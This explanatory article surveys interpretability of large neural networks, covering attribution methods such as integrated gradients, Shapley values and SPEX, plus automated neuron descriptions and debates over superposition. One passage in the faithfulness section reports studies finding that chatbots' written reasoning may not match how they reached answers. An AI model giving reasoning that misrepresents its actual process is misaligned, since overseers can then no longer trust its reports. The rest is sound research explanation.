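# Scalable, human-understandable explanations of large neural networks

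## What an explanation of a neural network has to do

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers called weights determine what each step does. Training sets the weights automatically by running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve the outputs. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions, sometimes trillions, of weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why such networks produce the outputs they do.

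*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces interpretability research from small models that people could read directly, such as decision trees, through methods for explaining a single decision of a larger network, to "mechanistic" interpretability, the study of how a network solves a whole class of problems. By the paper's demanding standard, a person understands a network's decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

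### Why a readable program is still a black box

Anyone who downloads an open neural network can print every weight, record every intermediate number as the model runs, change any of them and run it again. In that sense, neural networks are not the black boxes people often call them. But nobody can tell from those numbers why they lead to the model's behaviour. Anthropic made the same distinction in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023). The AI company's researchers knew the mathematics of a trained network exactly, down to the arithmetic in each neuron, but did not know why it resulted in the behaviour they saw.

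Elhage and colleagues (2021) compared explaining a neural network to working back from a compiled program to readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). The comparison is a little optimistic, because a language model, unlike a compiled program, never had source code.

Guessing is risky too, because networks often solve problems in ways a person would not. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. A person would add by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. Some image models recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, and some recognise a fish by the fingers of the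 person holding it.

### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Given the input "The capital of France is", a good model continues with "Paris". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This input has five, one per word. The model then looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

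A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that something about "France" can reach the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next word. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each token has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), all computed from its residual stream, and d is the number of entries in a key. The products in QKᵀ measure how well one token's query matches another's key. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

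The second part of the layer, the feed-forward or MLP part, works on each token separately, and it consists of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, each neuron computes one number, its activation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, write it as

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

where z is the residual stream as it enters the MLP part, w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's own weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it. The direction of that vector never changes from input to input. Only the amount does.

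After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so these five words produce about 2.3 million neuron activations. Recording all of them does not explain how the model arrived at "Paris".

### Features, neurons and superposition

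A neural network would be easy to explain if it came with a list of what each neuron represents, such as France or capital cities. Researchers call the items on such a list features, and by a feature they usually mean a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the term has no satisfying formal definition, and Choi and colleagues use it more broadly, for any function that turns a network's internal state into a single number.

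Most of the field came to believe that single neurons make poor dictionary entries. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars (example given in Anthropic, 2023). A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. For example, two neurons could store five concepts. If the neurons' activations are the two axes of a graph, each concept can be an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with the five arrows spaced evenly at 72 degrees. The dot product of the activations with a concept's arrow (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) measures how strongly that concept is present. When only one concept is active, its own arrow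 scores 1, the two neighbouring arrows score 0.31 and the two far ones score −0.81, so the active concept is clear. But when two concepts that are not neighbours are active, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along the concept between them. That concept scores 0.62 although it is absent, while the two that are present score 0.19 each.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of the same kind of mix-up, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once. The post also describes a very small network that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, so the features almost had to overlap.

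Researchers disagree about how much large language models use superposition, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread the original evidence. The dispute matters because superposition is the main reason researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that pull overlapping features apart.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind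 to give this judge, who has no reason to doubt it.

An explanation can also sound implausible and still be correct. Most people find it bizarre to explain modular addition in terms of Fourier transforms, but that is how the network does it.

A readable explanation may not fully match how a model reached its answer. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies that found this in the reasoning chatbots write out before they answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out any reasoning.

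People can't determine whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the model worked.

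A more direct measure is simulatability, which is how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's behaviour, including on changed inputs. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss and credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people guess the model's output from an input and an explanation, without access to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumes two models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way.

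Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should be judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies the network and so loses information, which means a critic can always find inputs where it doesn't match what the network does. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn." A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another. This approach is sensible, but a measured degree of faithfulness applies only to the models and inputs it was measured on.

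### What it takes to scale

A faithful explanation of one neuron is of little help to a person trying to understand half a million of them. For a framework to scale, the resources it needs should grow no faster than the model, and each explanation should take little human time. Together, the explanations should cover most of the model's behaviour and remain accurate on inputs that nobody tried when writing them.

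On cost and human time there is a worked case. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, had language models write descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

32 layers × 14,336 neurons = 458,752 neurons

458,752 neurons × $0.046 ≈ $21,000

A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need about 38,000 hours, or some 19 working years. Choi and colleagues scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. The automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's.

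Neurons are also fairly few in number. If a developer doubles the width of every layer, the number of neurons doubles while the number of weights roughly quadruples. Sparse autoencoders find far more features than there are neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the number at tens of millions for one published collection, which covers two modest models, and at hundreds of millions or even billions for the largest Llama 3.1 models. But the cost of explaining each feature has fallen quickly. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, would cost $1,300 if an open model wrote the explanations, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the lower rate, a billion explanations would cost under a million dollars, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

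Coverage looks harder to achieve. Choi and colleagues based their descriptions on the text that activated each neuron most strongly, but sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations. Larger models also involve more neurons in each step. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token for its predictions to stay almost as good. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A complete account of a single predicted word therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a perfect description.

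Perhaps for reasons like these, two leading groups have adopted more modest goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar move at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

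An explanation that fits one set of inputs may also fail on new ones. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people looked at the sentences that most activated a given direction and wrote down what the direction meant. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which dataset the sentences came from, though each answer fitted its own dataset well enough.

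### Putting an explanation to the test

Researchers check explanations in several ways, most of which Sharkey and colleagues list:

- In a prediction test, a person or another model uses the explanation to guess an activation or an output, and the tester compares the guess with the real value.
- In an intervention, the tester changes something inside the network and observes whether the output changes as the explanation predicts; for instance, activations copied from a run on "The capital of Italy is" might turn "Paris" into "Rome".
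- In a reconstruction test, the tester builds a substitute for part of the network out of the explanation, swaps it in and measures how much performance drops.
- Where people have built a small network to carry out a known algorithm, they can compare the explanation with the known answer.
- In a test of usefulness, people try to get a job done with the explanation, such as debugging a classifier, ideally against rivals who use other tools.

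The tests can disagree. For example, a hypothetical model might receive two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, and output B. In the available data, A and B agree 95% of the time. The fish classifier is roughly like this, with A as the fish and B as the angler's fingers. Someone might propose the explanation "it uses A", which is more plausible than "it uses B" because a fish classifier ought to look at the fish.

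| Test | If it used A | If it used B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict outputs on ordinary data | Output matches A | Output matches B | Matches A 95% of the time, B always |
| Change A, leave B alone | Output changes | Output stays the same | Stays the same |
| Change B, leave A alone | Output stays the same | Output changes | Changes |

The false explanation predicts correctly on 95% of inputs, a score most researchers would be glad to report, and has a 36% chance of a perfect score on a sample of 20. Yet changing A alone has no effect, which a single intervention is enough to show. Testing predictions on inputs where A and B differ could also have caught the error, but the tester would have had to suspect B and look for those inputs. In a real network, the tester has no list of alternatives like B to check.

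Interventions can also mislead. They may push a network into states it never enters in normal use, so the resulting behaviour reveals little about how it ordinarily works. Kadem and Zheng raise another problem, redundancy. Suppose the made-up model answered yes whenever A or B was yes. With both on, switching off either one changes nothing, so a tester who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Switching off both together avoids this mistake, but testing every pair of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would mean about 105 billion interventions, each of which typically takes a fresh run of the model.

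## Highlighting the parts of the input that mattered

An attribution method gives each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, a score for how much it contributed to one output. People usually see the scores as highlighting, such as coloured words in a prompt or bright areas on a photograph (a saliency map). The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, this is normally the score of the class it chose, and for a chatbot it can be the probability the model gives to the answer it wrote.

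### Gradients and removal

Gradients are one way to compute the scores. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes very slightly. In a model that computes 3x₁ + 2x₂, the gradients are 3 and 2. Computing the gradients for a whole image takes little more time than running the model once or twice. Words cannot change slightly, so in a language model the software uses the gradients with respect to the numbers in each token's starting vector.

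Gradients miss an input that has already had its full effect. Suppose an output rises in step with an input x until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real input:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

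With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the attribution is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is correct. For reasonably smooth models, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on the baseline.

The other way, removal, is to mask a word, run the model again, and score the word by how much the output drops. This takes one extra run per word. It also works on models whose internals are secret, because it uses only inputs and outputs.

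### Words that matter only together

Removing words one at a time mismeasures their importance when they work in combination. Suppose a small model outputs 1 if a text is about fast food and 0 otherwise, and the input is "Buy hot dogs". Removing either "hot" or "dogs" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two words get a total credit of 2 for an output of 1.

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on game theory, share out the credit so that the total is right. The idea is to add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each word makes when it arrives. If v(S) is the output when only the words in the set S are present, and n is the number of words, the value of word i is

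φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. For "hot" there are four such sets: no words, "Buy", "dogs", and "Buy" with "dogs". "Hot" makes a difference only when "dogs" is already there:

φ(hot) = ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 = ½

"Dogs" also gets ½ and "Buy" gets 0. The total is now correct, but the scores hide how the words combine, as a comparison with two other made-up models shows:

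| | Needs both words | Each word adds half | Either word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for "Buy hot dogs" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for "Buy dogs" | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Drop when "hot" is removed | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley value of "hot" | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values are identical, although the models respond differently to "Buy dogs". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives a more natural example, a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, so a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

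### Maps that barely depended on the network

In the 2010s, researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested the maps by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrawing the maps. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

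Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the maps still looked remarkably similar, and in one, the shape of a bird was visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

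A map can look right without depending on the network's weights because it partly copies the picture. Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's score by its distance from a baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero, so an object on a black background stands out whatever the network does. Convolutional networks also apply the same small filter at every position, so the gradient is constant across a uniform patch of sky and changes only at edges. Even random filters therefore trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Viewers expect the object to matter, so its outline looks like an explanation to them.

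The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but its results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed. If a photograph has one object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so similar maps would be expected.

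### Scoring the highlights

Depending on the weights is a low bar. Deletion and insertion scores test whether the highlighted parts matter to the output. In a deletion test, software removes the words in order, starting with the highest-scored, and runs the model after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the words in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. (Some researchers go further and look for a minimal set of words that provably fixes the answer.)

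Chatbots make these scores harder to interpret because they can fill in missing information with what they learned in training. Removing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from a prompt won't stop a model from naming Paris. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that this limits how much a model's output can change when the relevant sentences are removed.

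It is also less clear which output to explain. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the word "noir" depends both on "black" and on the French words the model has already written. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to an open model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Someone who asked why a summary contained an invented fact might see a similar result and wrongly conclude that the source document had little influence. To find out what role the document played, they would have to hold the model's earlier words fixed and divide the attribution among the document's words alone.

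Different methods also often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy every item on a short list of reasonable properties. They think asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because each defines importance differently. That is fair, but a doctor or judge looking at a highlighted document is unlikely to know which definition the highlighting is based on.

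### Finding combinations in long inputs

Computing an exact Shapley value requires running the model on every subset of the words, and n words have 2ⁿ subsets. That is about a million runs for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100. Sampling, which the popular method SHAP uses, helps with single-word scores because there are only n of them to estimate. Sampling doesn't solve the problem of scoring combinations, since a 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words and a 1,000-word text has over 8 trillion. Earlier methods that scored groups could handle only about 20 words.

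Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, handles inputs of about 1,000 words. It first masks many different sets of words and records the output each time. For a written answer, the output is the probability the model assigns to its original answer, given the masked prompt.

The outputs for all 2ⁿ maskings can be rewritten exactly as a sum with one term for each group of words. This is a version of the Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. The size of the term for a pair of words is

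(output with both − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither) / 4

averaged over all the ways of masking the other words. For "hot" and "dogs" this gives ¼ in the model that needs both words, 0 in the model where each adds half, and −¼ in the model where either is enough. The term therefore separates the three models that Shapley values could not tell apart.

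Computing every term would still be infeasible, so SPEX assumes the terms are sparse, meaning that nearly all are close to zero and the large ones involve only a few words. The masks follow a pattern that combines all 2ⁿ terms into 256 sums. If few terms are large, many of the sums contain just one large term, which SPEX then has to identify.

To identify the group of words that a large term belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some words flipped, so that masked words become visible and visible words become masked. Suppose the only large term in a sum belongs to "hot" and "dogs". Flipping either word reverses the sign of the sum, while flipping "Buy" leaves it unchanged, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 words, but SPEX flips groups of words chosen with an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages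 from noisy signals. About 50 repeats are then enough for groups of up to five words. Once SPEX has identified a term, it subtracts that term from other sums, which may leave another large term on its own.

Kang and colleagues used three different ways of collapsing the terms, so the number of runs is roughly

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n

or about 25,000 for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000. A text ten times as long needs only half as many runs again, provided that the number of important combinations does not grow with it.

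The researchers measured faithfulness by how well the terms in an explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings of the same input. They report the result as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On long inputs, SPEX scored up to 20% higher than methods that give each word a single score. SHAP values had an R² below zero, though they were not designed for this measure.

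Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle. For a question about 128 sentences of Wikipedia text, the strongest group of three sentences SPEX found was the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary. This match makes the explanation plausible, but a model doesn't necessarily use the sentences a person would.

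*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) counts SPEX among the methods that do not yet meet all of the paper's standards. One standard is testing on at least dozens of varied tasks, and the main SPEX experiments used three datasets. Yu also co-authored SPEX.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the tens of thousands of runs needed to explain one answer by noticing that important combinations are usually built from smaller important ones. In 20 examples from two tasks, they took the groups of words with the largest terms and dropped one word from each. Over 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had terms among the largest.

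ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs and trains a set of decision trees, which take much less compute to run than the model, to predict those outputs. Each tree checks for one word after another, such as "never" and then "fails", and each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before. Trees find a combination by first finding one of its words, so they work well when at least one word in the combination also has an effect on its own. They would do poorly on a model that responded only when exactly one of two words was present, because neither word would have an effect on average. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier terms from the trees, without running the large model again, and keeps the largest terms, of which about 200 are enough.

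On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only three to five times faster overall, but the models were small, and with a larger one the runs would take up most of the time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25% higher than that of a linear model with one score per word. The inputs ranged from about 60 image patches and words to 512 words. For a 512-word text, Butler and colleagues' settings required between 9,000 and 37,000 runs.

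Both methods scale well with model size, in that a bigger model needs more compute per run but not more runs. They scale less well with prompt length. To explain an answer about a whole book, a user would have to mask paragraphs or chapters instead of words, and would get a coarser highlight.

### Explaining one model through another

A cheaper option is to run the maskings on a small open model and assume that the results hold for a large, closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, propose a way to check that assumption. For a yes-or-no question, the tester takes the log-odds of the answer from each model:

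ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The tester then deletes one sentence from the prompt, runs both models again and records how much ℓ changes, and repeats this for every other sentence. Correlated values of ℓ mean that the models give similar answers, but the small model's highlights can replace the large one's only if the changes in ℓ are also correlated, because that shows the same sentences led to both models' answers.

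Deleting the same part of the input often affects different models differently. Across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, tested on 3,270 questions, the median r² between two models was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of deletion. The best pair, two versions of the same Llama model, reached 0.83 on deletions. Attention patterns were more consistent between the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but they barely predicted which deletions would matter. Highlights based on attention could therefore be similar across models and still be wrong.

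These figures also pool thousands of prompts, so even a high figure would not guarantee that the small model is right about a particular answer. ProxySPEX has an advantage here because it trains its trees on the large model's own responses to that particular prompt. Chlenski and colleagues could not test Claude or GPT-5 models because those services do not provide the probabilities required for the check.

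### What a highlight leaves out

Removal methods run the model on text that nobody would write. SPEX and ProxySPEX mask about half the words at a time, so a 400-word review loses around 200. Their R² scores are also measured on half-masked reviews. A high score therefore shows that the explanation predicts the model's response to half-masked text, but the model may treat intact text differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats an attribution as valid only if training prepared the model for masked inputs.

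Filling the gaps with likely words makes the text more natural but changes what the test measures. After "Buy hot", a likely next word is "dogs", so the filler might put back the word that the tester had removed, and "dogs" would seem not to matter. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the parts of the input are statistically independent, and words in a sentence never are.

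Even an accurate highlight shows only which parts of the input mattered. Butler and colleagues describe their method as finding which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave the question of how the model computes its answer from them to other research. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *ConEx* that a saliency map shows where in an image a model's evidence is, but not what the model detected there. Sometimes the location is enough, as a highlight on the angler's fingers would be to show that the fish classifier relied on them. But a highlight on an elephant would look much the same whether the network had recognised the animal's shape or only the texture of its skin.

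## Describing what individual neurons do

To find out what a network recognised in an input, and not only where, researchers have to look at what its parts respond to. Neurons are the natural parts to start with because every network already has them and a neuron's activity at a given token is a single number. If a neuron is strongly active whenever a text mentions the Titanic and hardly ever otherwise, "mentions of the Titanic" is a reasonable description of it.

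Writing such descriptions by hand takes too long for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so since 2023 researchers have mostly generated them with language models.

### Describe, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023):

1. A language model reads the passages on which a neuron was most active, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
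2. A second model receives the description and some passages without the activations. It simulates the neuron, which means that it guesses the activation at every token.
3. Software correlates the guesses with the real activations, and the correlation is the description's score.

If the real activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, the guesses are s₁, s₂ and so on, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

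score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Here is a made-up neuron on a five-word passage, with three candidate descriptions:

| | We | sailed | on | the | Titanic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | |
| Guesses from "the Titanic" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.97 |
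| Guesses from "ships and sea travel" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Guesses from "the last word of a sentence" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.97 |

For the first description, both averages are 2, and the score is 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97. The second description is arguably better, since it accounts for the weak response to "sailed", but it scores lower because the simulating model guessed 8 there and the real value was 2. The third description is wrong but ties for first because "Titanic" happens to end the sentence. A passage with "Titanic" in the middle would reveal the error. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct unless the passages are varied.

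The first results were poor. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Results like these helped turn much of the field away from neurons.

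A low score could mean that the neuron has no short description, that the first model missed a good one, or that the second misapplied it. Later work suggests that poor descriptions were at least part of the problem. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 8 billion weights to describe Llama's neurons, and its descriptions scored 0.61 on average. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.7%, because one is an average correlation and the other a share of neurons, and the networks were different. A correlation of 0.61 is also not especially high, since it means that the guesses account for about 37% of the variation in the real activations (0.61² ≈ 0.37). The human expert did slightly worse, so matching a human is a low standard here.

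### Labels that fit and still mislead

A description can also score well but be misleading. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), people's descriptions changed with the dataset. Suppose a neuron responds to lists of names. In a collection of sports reports, the passages that activated it most would be team line-ups, and a reader would label it "football teams". In a collection of film reviews, they would be cast lists, and the label would be "actors". Each label would predict the neuron's activations quite well in its own collection but fail in the other.

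Even with perfect data, these descriptions would be incomplete, because they cover only what makes a neuron active. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* and most later work leave out how the neuron then affects the output. Geva and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), had treated a neuron as both detecting a pattern in the text and promoting certain words as the continuation.

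Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It is active when a prompt asks about a certain password-cracking program, which is called John the Ripper, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if judged only by these inputs and not by its effect on the output. Choi and colleagues' description of this neuron does not mention John.

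Cammarata found the same kind of error with a neuron that responds to the Titanic. The neuron also seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but in those passages it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The software missed this because it had looked only at the text before each activation.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

If tools can make a coherent neuron look incoherent, the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons is worth re-examining. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence, including a 2020 paper that introduced superposition with an example from Inception v1. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence.

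The most famous case is the Inception v1 neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined it. Earlier researchers had relied on feature visualisation, in which software adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear in these images whatever the neuron detected. The team made the software produce images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and also looked for images that suppressed the neuron.

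They concluded that a V shape activated the neuron. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat had the same effect as cats and cars, while balls, wheels and round faces moved the activation in the opposite direction. This is better evidence than a reinterpretation of the old pictures would be, because the new description also fits images unrelated to cats or cars.

The 2020 example was a circuit in which a car signal appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and coauthors thought the network was storing "car" in a spare combination of neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as cars and dogs often do.

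Cammarata attributes most of the remaining difficulty in interpreting Inception v1 to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in a model of the same size trained on the same data.

Superposition also implies that a network short of neurons should start using the same ones for unrelated concepts. 高 reports that Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable, but each responded to a wider range of features. One responded to curves and rings in general, where the original network had used ten detectors for curves at different angles.

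*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical result that suggests the opposite. It analyses a model in which the world contains many possible things but any one input contains few of them. If activations cannot be negative and there are enough neurons, the best code gives each thing its own neuron. If there are too few neurons, the best code spreads each thing over many of them, much as superposition predicts. Both results may be right, because the theorem concerns a code that preserves as much information as possible, whereas a network trained to name the object in a photograph can discard details such as the exact angle of a curve. A language model has to handle almost any question, so it can probably discard less.

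It also matters who finds the neurons readable. Cammarata has studied neurons for years, whereas *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* tested 22 ordinary viewers on AlexNet, an even older image model. They saw rows of images and had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. The correct row followed either the activation of a single neuron or a principal component, a direction that combines many neurons and along which the activations vary a lot. On average, people did better with the principal components in every layer. This result may not carry over to newer models, because AlexNet has the kind of old design that Cammarata considers unusually messy.

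### What "90% of neuron poles" means

The claim that drew the most attention comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In the formula for Llama's neurons, SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z), the first factor works as a gate. If w₁ · z is 4, the first factor is about 3.9, so the gate is open and the second factor decides the sign. A second factor of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, and −2 gives about −7.9. If w₁ · z is negative, the gate is almost closed, with the first factor between −0.28 and 0. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two poles can have different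 causes and opposite effects. For example, the "John" neuron promotes "John" through its negative pole, which someone who looked only at its positive activations would miss.

Counting poles separately makes a neuron look cleaner, because a neuron with one role for each sign of its activation counts as two clean poles rather than one neuron with two roles. This seems fair as long as readers remember that it doubles the number of descriptions, to about 917,500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

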